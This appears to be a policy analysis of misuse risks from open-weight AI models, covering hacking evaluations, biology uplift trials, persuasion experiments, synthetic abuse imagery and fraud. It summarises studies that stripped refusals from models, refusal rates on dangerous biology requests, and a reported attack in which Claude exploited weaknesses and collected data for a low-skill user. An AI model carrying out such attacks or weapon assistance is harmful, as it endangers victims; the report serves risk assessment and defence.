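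The lag was more accurate as a forecast of equal performance. On 8 December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the gap as having "broadly held". On one network, Kimi completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, which is no real difference with so few attempts. Neither model completed the hardest network.

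A hospital or power company deciding how quickly to repair its systems should therefore plan for a shorter lag than the measured one. An attacker who can try ten times needs a model to succeed only once, and an open model could do that months before one matched the June frontier. A steady lag also doesn't limit what open models can eventually do. In the spring of 2026, closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and open models had made the same jumps by the end of the year.

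### Refusals and biology

AISI warns that its hacking results can't be used to estimate the lag in other subjects. SaferAI, whose test also covered biology, estimated that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind two leading closed models. This is the only estimate that covers biology, and it is rough, so the lag in dangerous biology is much less certain than the lag in hacking.

The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks. The model did refuse most of 30 hacking requests from CAISI, apparently because CAISI had written them to have an openly malicious purpose. When CAISI gave it ten technical tasks that involved building an attack on a software flaw, without an openly malicious purpose, it never refused. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

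CAISI and AISI measured the American models' hacking skill with the outer safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot switch these safeguards off, so someone whose requests Claude refuses may get more help from an open model that scores lower than Claude on every benchmark.

### Models that stay private

Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling access to it, the lag between the laboratories is three months longer than the published figure. The published lag therefore probably understates the technical gap between them.

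A lag counted from the date defenders gain access to the closed model is a better measure of the time they have. A hospital can't use a model to repair its systems until the developer gives access to the hospital or its software suppliers. Anthropic limits who can use Mythos 5 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*), so the five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it were useful mainly to the organisations that had access.

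Developers of open-weight models also hold back some capabilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, 11 days before releasing the weights, and had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks. The published model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. If further training could restore this ability, a skilled group might get more out of the weights than AISI did, and the lag behind closed models would be shorter than the tests suggest.

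### Hardware and running costs

Few people could run the strongest open models at home. Holding Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in memory at one byte each takes at least 35 NVIDIA H100 processors, which would cost about $875,000. K3.1 Pro appears to use the same base. Muse Spark Open is smaller, with 816 billion parameters, and uses only 42 billion of them for each token. This reduces the computation, but all the parameters normally stay in memory because the next token may use different ones.

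Renting is far cheaper. AISI calculated that, at developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. Martin reported that each successful attack on the newer networks cost about $42 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

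Open weights only partly explain these low prices. The large savings in AISI's figures come from a comparison with expensive flagship models. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test.

The cost of hardware therefore does little to stop a criminal group that can pay a few hundred dollars for computing time. It may push less skilled users towards companies that host open models, which can notice abuse and close accounts. That effect may fade as smaller models improve. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less before. If this held for hacking, a home computer could run a model as capable as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. It may take longer, because Epoch AI's finding was about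 general performance, and open models have had the most trouble with long attacks.

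## What harm text alone can enable

A model that reads and writes only text can still give its user explanations, plans and working code. How much harm these can do depends on what else the user needs. Breaking into a computer network takes little besides commands and code, whereas making a biological weapon takes materials and laboratory work, which no language model can supply. Persuasion and fraud rely mostly on words, but the sender still has to reach people and, in fraud, collect their money.

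### Biology

Someone planning a biological attack would have to choose an approach, obtain materials and equipment, produce something dangerous in a laboratory, and release it. A text-only model can help plan every stage. It can summarise scientific papers, explain a technique, suggest why an experiment failed, and write software that analyses genetic sequences. It can't provide the materials or the laboratory, or do the handwork, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Biologists learn much of this handwork by watching others and practising.

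Text can sometimes help people get materials too. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model, describes a test of how well 13 open models could get past such screening. The best of them, Kimi K3, averaged 46 points out of 100. Reflection AI ordered no DNA and used other language models as judges, so the score doesn't show that a real supplier would have accepted the orders.

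Language models already beat specialists on written questions. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). By November 2026 all 13 open models in Reflection AI's tests scored between 48% and 61% on 100 text-only questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The median expert scored below 31% on questions matched to their own field. These tests measure a model's knowledge. Researchers have to run trials with people to find out whether an untrained person can use that knowledge.

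### Trials with novices

The largest laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well. The models were the best available at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block answers about dangerous biology. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

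Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people who had only the internet (6.6%). The models may have helped more with individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through each procedure before they failed. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

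The trial therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit. Its organisers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that written advice is a poor substitute for watching someone do the work. However, the trial didn't isolate the effect of text, because 60% of the people with models also gave them pictures as input.

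Models helped far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to both weapons and medicine. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to 17%. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of those percentages.) On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet.

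The models made no clear difference on one long virology problem, for which the researchers had given everybody the key published paper. The researchers suspect that this removed the models' main advantage, which was finding the right source. The results on written questions come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models. About 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, even though the models included closed ones such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. So people didn't need an open-weight model to get this kind of help in mid-2025.

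Planning an attack is also done in writing, but the measured benefit of using a model has been smaller there. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used ordinary internet search and others used an unreleased frontier model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

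The Amazon team called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. A smaller but real benefit could fail this standard. Only the radiological plans met it, and Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model. Biological plans improved the least. By the specialists' lowest average estimate, those written with the model had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are expert guesses.

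The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that two earlier planning studies, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and GPT-4 and the other by the research organisation RAND, found that language models gave no significant benefit over the internet. Those studies used much weaker models than the ones people can now download.

Reflection AI ran the only one of these trials about open-weight models. It gave 20 people from outside science and engineering five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used the company's own model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total.

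Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Its trial can't support that conclusion, because no group worked with the internet alone. The trial can at most show whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, and with ten people in each group it can hardly show that. The score of 56 also deserves more attention than the average, because if one user in ten gets much further than the rest, that user could be a malicious one.

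Most of these trials focused on people with little training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Experts might use a model to work outside their own field. The low success rates among novices therefore offer little reassurance about people with laboratory experience.

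### Cyberattacks

A text-only model is well suited to attacking computer networks. An intruder finds a flaw in a program, writes code to exploit it, moves from one machine to the next and copies data, all through typed commands. A model with access to a command line can do this itself. The intruder still needs computing time and a route into the target, and extortion also requires a way to collect payment. Defenders may notice the intrusion and cut it off, and some isolated systems can be reached only through an insider or physical access.

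GLM-5.2 reads and writes only text, yet the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks at all four levels of difficulty. Restricting a model to text therefore does almost nothing to limit hacking.

Open models have more trouble with long or unusual attacks. Reflection AI tested several on 50 private challenges from the security company Irregular, and the two best solved 31. Most models solved nearly all the easy challenges, but none solved more than six of the 14 hard ones, and only one solved the single expert challenge. Better supporting software might raise these scores, because Reflection AI had not adapted its own for hacking. On the other hand, a real intruder faces defenders who respond, which the challenges didn't include.

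### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing the text-only model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the most harm that a skilled attacker could do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the attacker had technical expertise, could collect specialised data, and had at least a million dollars to spend on computing. Such an attacker could train an existing model much further but couldn't build one as good from scratch. The researchers then made versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and were as capable as possible at biology or hacking.

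They compared these versions with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, though often by a small margin. In four more tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model scored about as well as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. It answered written questions very well but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

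The extra training made little difference to hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals did not help. On professional-level puzzles the altered model improved slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3. Neither model could complete any of five simulated networks without hints. The researchers attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but probably not on a live system without alerting its owner.

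Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a small amount of risk in biology and would not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to publish the weights. The comparison with other open models probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, because the researchers hadn't given those models the same harmful training. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve with better tools, or by restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. They warned that a series of releases could eventually reach a dangerous level even if each one added little.

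METR reviewed the method before the release, but considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. It didn't assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also didn't consider attackers with larger budgets, or the possibility that a biology company would retrain the model extensively and publish the new version.

OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent ones. The sixth asked for clear criteria for rating a model "High", and METR considered it only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them, so outsiders can't check how close the altered model came to the limit. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account of the review, and asked METR to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study. METR said its conclusions hadn't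 changed.

Later models have made the study's hacking results obsolete. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through OpenAI's simulated networks unaided. Within a year, Kimi K3 had completed a different network, with 32 steps, in one of ten attempts. Biology results have changed less, at least on written questions. In Reflection AI's pathogen test, no later model beat gpt-oss-120b by more than 13 percentage points.

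The models' willingness to help has changed more. When Reflection AI tested the 13 models on 398 high-risk biology requests, gpt-oss refused 61%. Muse Glimmer refused 77% and Beam 65%, while the other ten each refused 36% or less. Most of the newer open models will therefore help with dangerous biology more readily than gpt-oss, even before anyone alters them.

### Persuasion and fraud

Anyone who wants to deceive or persuade people in writing needs convincing words and a way to deliver them. A model can write the words in almost unlimited quantity, adapt them to each reader and keep up a conversation for hours. It can't supply accounts that a platform will accept, a list of targets, or the targets' attention. A fraudster also needs a way to receive the money before a bank blocks the transfer.

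In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that language models were more persuasive than every group of people they competed against in four experiments. The nearly 19,000 conversations were all typed, without images, sound or video. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or a model, then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

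| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved (points) | Additional change achieved by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the researchers let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare. The models' main advantage seems to have been how much they wrote and how quickly. They wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also poor at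 noticing when their partner made things up.

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, a model raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months.

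That decay matters more for propaganda than for fraud, since a fraud victim only has to stay persuaded until they send the money. But the experiments didn't test fraud. The participants had agreed to take part in a paid study and typically talked for 14 minutes, whereas most people ignore a message from a stranger. Raising money for a well-known charity is also easier than getting someone to send money to a criminal.

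All the models in these experiments were closed. Open models can probably persuade people too, because persuasion doesn't seem to require the best model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier large experiments in which the amount of factual content mattered more than model size or how closely messages were tailored to the reader. Any current open model can quickly produce a lot of factual-sounding text. Only an experiment with open models could show how much of the closed models' advantage over human experts they share.

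### Documented misuse of open-weight models

The most direct report of criminal or state use comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm. It found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had adopted DeepSeek and other open models, according to OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. The groups gave the models routine tasks and used AI to develop advanced malware. Their attacks have more than doubled since they began using AI. TeamT5 couldn't always identify which model a group had used. The timing also doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because the groups might have hired more people or received new orders.

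*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) predicted that open models would help attackers develop malicious software faster and make social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) more effective. When GLM-5.2 came out, Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that criminals who buy malicious chatbots or stolen access to closed models could now download GLM-5.2 and use it to write phishing emails and fraud scripts. This is a reasonable inference from the model's abilities, but Bass didn't describe any actual crime committed with it.

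Lawfare described a real attack by someone who appeared to have little skill. The attacker gave vague instructions to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. The article argues that the attacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally. That may well be true, but the confirmed misuse in this case involved closed models.

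Misuse of open models is harder to document than misuse of closed ones, because a downloaded copy leaves no account history for its developer to read and publish. Investigators have to infer the model's role from whatever the attacker leaves behind, as TeamT5 did. Counting known cases would therefore overstate the danger of closed models relative to open ones. These reports also cover only computer security, so they are no evidence that nobody has tried a biological attack.

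### The argument from the lack of catastrophes

Some supporters of open release reply that people have long had dangerous knowledge and have seldom used it. Zuckerberg's remark about harmful compounds is one version of this argument. The argument has some force, because very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and those who do still have to succeed in the laboratory. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 95% of the people with unrestricted models failed to complete the core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided.

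A few years without a catastrophic attack are weak evidence that open models won't enable one. Suppose they created a 5% chance of such an attack each year. The chance of three years without one would be 0.95³, or about 86%. Yet the risk would be serious. If an attack killed a million people, a 5% annual chance would mean an average of 50,000 deaths a year. Three years without an attack are better evidence against a very high risk, because at 50% a year the chance of that happening would be only 12.5%.

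Most of that record also concerns weaker models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 on three well-defended networks, became available for download only in November 2026. A serious biological project could take much longer than the few weeks that have passed since.

The argument is stronger for everyday cybercrime and fraud, because criminals make many attempts and victims usually notice the successful ones. If open models had already made most attackers far more capable, security researchers should be seeing many sophisticated attacks. In June 2026, one researcher told Axios that many of the AI-written attack tools he had seen weren't very good, and that few attackers had the skill to use AI on a massive scale. He said this three weeks before Kimi K3 was released.

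## What harm needs generated images, sound or video

The main kinds of abuse that depend on images, sound or video are sexual images of children, sexual images of adults made without their consent, fraud with cloned voices, and fabricated footage of real people. A model that writes only text cannot produce this material itself. How much a text-only limit protects the public depends on how much harm the model would otherwise have added and on which tools people already use. Bengio and colleagues found these abuses well documented, but had little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

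### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts find child abuse images online and work to get them removed. In 2025 the analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). That was 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). All the growth was in video. The analysts found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. They placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most extreme category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

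These totals imply that the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,500 in 2025. It has since risen sharply, with the IWF finding 6,310 in the first half of 2026 alone, as Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. These counts depend partly on where analysts look, and the IWF can't see the private devices and encrypted networks where people also make and trade this material. The figures are therefore stronger evidence of the problem's large scale than of its exact trend. AI-generated material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery the IWF handles.

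The children in generated abuse imagery are often real. Offenders train models on photographs of known victims and produce new scenes of abuse, some more extreme than the originals. In some cases IWF analysts can tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the child and know that the event never happened. In the first half of 2026, under-18s in the UK reported 420 cases of sexual imagery of themselves that they believed was faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

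Open-weight image models are the usual tool for making synthetic abuse images. Casper and colleagues describe altered versions of these models as the most common tool, and the IWF calls downloadable models offenders' "tool of choice". Casper and colleagues rely partly on earlier IWF work, so the two statements aren't independent, and neither includes a percentage. The claim is still credible given what the IWF has seen of offenders' reasoning. Some offender forums ban members who use cloud services to make these images, because they fear that the provider could identify them. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models, including some that imitated identified victims.

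A text-only model could still contribute to child abuse. The IWF has found chatbots that act out sexual abuse scenarios with users, and it lists technical help among its concerns about chatbots. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Those reports cover written material, such as guides to grooming, as well as images.

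### Sexual images of adults

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 variants the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women. The targets ranged from celebrities to people with fewer than 10,000 followers on social media.

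Hawkins and colleagues read the descriptions of these variants but didn't generate images with them, so they couldn't establish how many users made sexual pictures, although many of the descriptions indicated that purpose. The study also left out privately shared variants, and a single downloaded variant can produce any number of images.

The same is happening with video. Kamachee and colleagues searched discussion forums for ten popular families of open-weight video models. Two families accounted for 86% of the results on sexual forums, compared with 40% on ordinary ones. The researchers couldn't count non-consensual videos directly, so they used sexual content in general as a stand-in. Their figures therefore indicate which models people prefer for sexual video, but don't measure the number of victims.

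Closed services can fail badly too. In late December 2025, users of one company's image editor began altering photographs of real people, producing up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. The company could at least change its service in response.

### Cloned voices and other fraud

The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) is the first of the FBI's annual reports on internet crime to include losses from AI-related scams. It lists 22,364 such complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million. Victims lost nearly $21 billion to all cyber-enabled crime, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so AI-related scams made up about 4% of the total. The table shows the four types of fraud that the FBI discusses in most detail.

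| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | How criminals use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632.0 million | Written conversations; fake videos and voices of celebrities and executives |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | Emails that imitate a company's managers; some cloned voices |
| Romance and confidence | $19.0 million | Fake profiles and scripts; cloned voices of relatives |
| Employment | $12.6 million | Altered or synthetic voices in job interviews |

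Only a small part of these losses clearly depended on a cloned voice. In a "distress" scam, the caller imitates a relative who is in trouble and needs money at once. Victims lost just over $5 million to these calls, less than 1% of the AI-related total. Even if all the losses in the last three rows had required generated sound or video, they would make up only about 7% of that total.

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the total, so most of the uncertainty lies there. Fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, which a text-only model can do, and to make videos of famous people endorsing the scheme. The FBI doesn't separate the losses from these two uses, so generated media may have played a part in anything from a few percent of the losses to most of them.

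The FBI's totals are also too low, because they include only cases in which the victim noticed or suspected AI. Investment fraud as a whole cost more than $8 billion, and the FBI thinks many victims didn't realise how far AI was involved. Financial loss is a poor measure of the harm from fake job interviews, since the applicants usually want access to the employer's network.

### Whether video persuades better than text

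People often assume that a fabricated video is far more persuasive than a written lie. In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested the broader assumption that video is much more persuasive than text. They ran two experiments with 72 political video clips and 7,609 Americans. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch the video, read a detailed transcript of it, or join a control group.

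Participants were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video than if they read a transcript. The format had much less effect on their attitudes and on what they intended to do. Compared with the control group, the video moved opinion at most about twice as far as the transcript did.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested invented political scandals on 5,750 Americans. Up to half believed the fabricated videos, but the same stories were about as credible when presented as audio recordings or written headlines. In the first study, video did make events more believable, possibly because that study used real footage, while the fakes in the second predated today's much better video generators.

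Both experiments showed the message to people who had agreed to take part. On a social network, a video may attract viewers who would have scrolled past a paragraph, and neither experiment measured that effect. The results still suggest that limiting models to text would make propaganda less persuasive by a smaller amount than most people would expect, especially as language models can already out-argue skilled human persuaders in typed conversation. Video may matter more for fraud and personal attacks. Someone who fakes a video of a colleague taking a bribe needs viewers to believe that it happened, and Wittenberg and colleagues found that video's advantage over text was larger for belief than for persuasion.

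### Labels and watermarks

A company that runs a closed model can mark everything the model generates. It can label the file as AI-generated or add a watermark, a faint pattern in the picture or sound that software can detect. The company does this on its own computers, so customers can't skip the step, although they may later damage or remove the mark.

Someone running an open-weight model can leave out the step that adds a watermark. A developer can instead train the model to include the watermark in whatever it generates, but Tse and colleagues point out that further training or direct changes to the weights can remove this kind too. Hawkins and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic media to make the results identifiable, but a provider that builds in a mark has no way to keep it in a copy that somebody runs at home.

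A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 generated pictures, and 900 of them come from services that mark everything. Checking for marks would identify those 900, but the other 100 would probably include a large share of the pictures made to deceive, because people planning a deception have the most reason to choose a tool that doesn't add marks.

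A label would do little to prevent several of these harms, even if it stayed attached to the content. A sexual image humiliates the person it depicts whether or not viewers know it is fake. A parent who answers a call in an imitation of their child's voice has no file to check for a label.

### One model and the total supply

A text-only limit prevents the published version of a model from generating pictures or voices, but its effect on total abuse depends on what would-be abusers do instead. For example, if 1,000 people would have misused the missing feature and 95% of them turn to another tool, the limit stops 50 people.

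Nobody knows the real share, but the history of one family of image models suggests that it is high. The developer trained the first generation on web data that included sexual images, filtered such images out for the second, and appears to have included them again for the third. On a large model-sharing site, Kamachee and colleagues found at least 179,000 search results for sexual content from the first generation, 128 from the second and more than 300,000 from the third. Filtering was probably a major reason for the drop, though changes in the model's design may also have put users off the second generation. But the first generation remained available, so people who wanted such content could keep using it and later adopt the third.

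Kamachee and colleagues still reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards on new models are pointless once unsafe ones are in circulation. They argue that making abuse harder reduces it, even if some people get past the safeguards. The IWF's video figures partly support this view. Offenders had plenty of open image models in 2024, yet analysts found only 13 AI-generated videos that year. Thousands appeared in 2025, as video generators improved. Older tools don't fully replace better ones, so a developer that holds back a new ability can delay harm until someone else publishes an equally good version.

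Most developers of language models are probably not in that position. Casper and colleagues describe 2025 as a major year for advanced open image and video models, which people can use whether or not the next language model can generate images. Open voice cloning is also available, since Kyutai eventually released a small model that can do it. The IWF reports that open image and video tools trail commercial ones by several months and that the gap is narrowing, so even a new ability may not stay scarce for long.

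A text-only model can also help people use these separate tools. Image and video generators commonly work from a written description, and a speech model reads out a script. A language model can write the descriptions and scripts, as well as the software that connects the tools. This probably adds little for someone who wants a single picture and can describe it in a sentence, but it could matter more to a fraudster who wants a different script for each of several thousand victims.

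A single model that handles text, images, sound and video would be more convenient than several separate ones, and convenience affects how many people commit abuse. The IWF has seen single applications replace tasks that used to take several tools, which lets people without technical skill produce abuse images. A developer that leaves image generation out of its language model avoids publishing another all-in-one tool. Someone else can still build one by joining the text model to an open image generator, and its users would then need no more skill than if the developer had included image generation.

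A text-only limit would therefore reduce the supply of abuse tools most if the withheld feature were clearly better than anything people could already download. For an ordinary language model, the limit mainly prevents the developer's own product from being used to make the images. The developers of specialised image, voice and video models have far more influence over the total supply. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed public documents for the ten video model families and found that most contained nothing about removing sexual material from the training data. None described testing whether further training could make the model produce such material.

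## What image input adds to misuse

A text-only limit can also apply to a model's input, so that users can ask for anything in writing but can't show it a photograph. This could matter in a laboratory, because biologists judge much of their work by eye. They check whether cells look healthy under a microscope, or read the pattern of bands on a gel, a slab of jelly that separates DNA or proteins by size. When an experiment fails, they often show such pictures to colleagues and ask what to do next, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. A model that reads images can give similar advice. The limit hinders a misuser less if a written description can replace the picture.

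### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can give this kind of help. It recruited 68 virologists, who wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 contain an image and 101 are text only. The questions cover methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons, though SecureBio left out material it considered too hazardous.

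In the usual format, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model must select all the true ones and no others. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right once in 16 attempts and a ten-statement question right once in 1,024. Expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, even on questions in their own specialities. Because one wrong choice makes the whole answer wrong, the score doesn't mean that experts give bad advice four times out of five. The answer key also reflects what several virologists agreed on, and SecureBio found that individual experts often miss that consensus.

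The table shows which questions each score comes from.

| Test-taker | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | Original set, matched to their specialities | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All 322 | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All 322 | 37.6% |
| OpenAI's o3 | All 322 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | All 322 | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Probably the 101 text-only questions | 38.6% |
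| Expert virologists | 107 text-only questions, revised set | 21.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 107 text-only questions, revised set | 50.5% |
| Beam | 107 text-only questions, revised set | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | 107 text-only questions, revised set | 56.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 reads only text, so its score almost certainly comes from the questions without images. eWeek listed that score beside other models' full-set scores without mentioning this. In that list R1 appears to come second, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the two models probably answered different sets of questions.

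### Why the two sets of scores don't measure the value of images

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the text-only questions and 45% of those with images, for a score of about 50% on the full set. The 15-point gap might arise because the model reads photographs badly, or because virologists tend to attach photographs to questions about harder techniques. In the second case, the model would have done worse on those questions even with a perfect description of each picture.

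The experts' results are a rough check on this. The experts averaged 22.1% on the original set and 21.1% on the revised text-only questions, which suggests that the two kinds of question are about equally hard for people, though they may not be equally hard for a model.

SecureBio plotted both sets of scores when it assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before OpenAI released the model. With the outer biological filters switched off, the later of two test versions scored 52.0% on the full set and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. Comparing both sets of scores for one model avoids the differences between models that make R1's score hard to interpret. But the two sets still contain different questions, so the comparison can't show what the images contribute.

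Scores are also harder to compare over time because the test has changed. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, of which 172 need an image and 107 do not. The total fell while the number of text-only questions rose from 101 to 107, so SecureBio must have added or reworked some questions as well as removing others. Even scores on the text-only questions are therefore not quite comparable between versions.

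### How open models do without images

Reflection AI used only the 107 text-only questions when it tested its open-weight model, Beam, against 12 other open models. GLM-5.2, which can't read images, came first. Inkling, which can, came second with 55.5%, about one question behind, so their order means little. Beam tied for third with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model evidently doesn't need to read images to match the best open models on the text-only questions, where all of the leaders scored more than twice as high as the experts.

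Three related SecureBio tests contain no images, and Beam beat the experts on those too. It scored 48.5% on routine molecular biology, where the median expert scored below 33%, and 37.9% on a test of very rare specialist knowledge, where biologists with doctorates averaged below 14%. It scored 61% on practical work with dangerous pathogens, the highest of the 13 models. That last test covers the viruses that a panel of experts considered most open to misuse, so SecureBio was able to write 100 questions about the most worrying laboratory work without using images.

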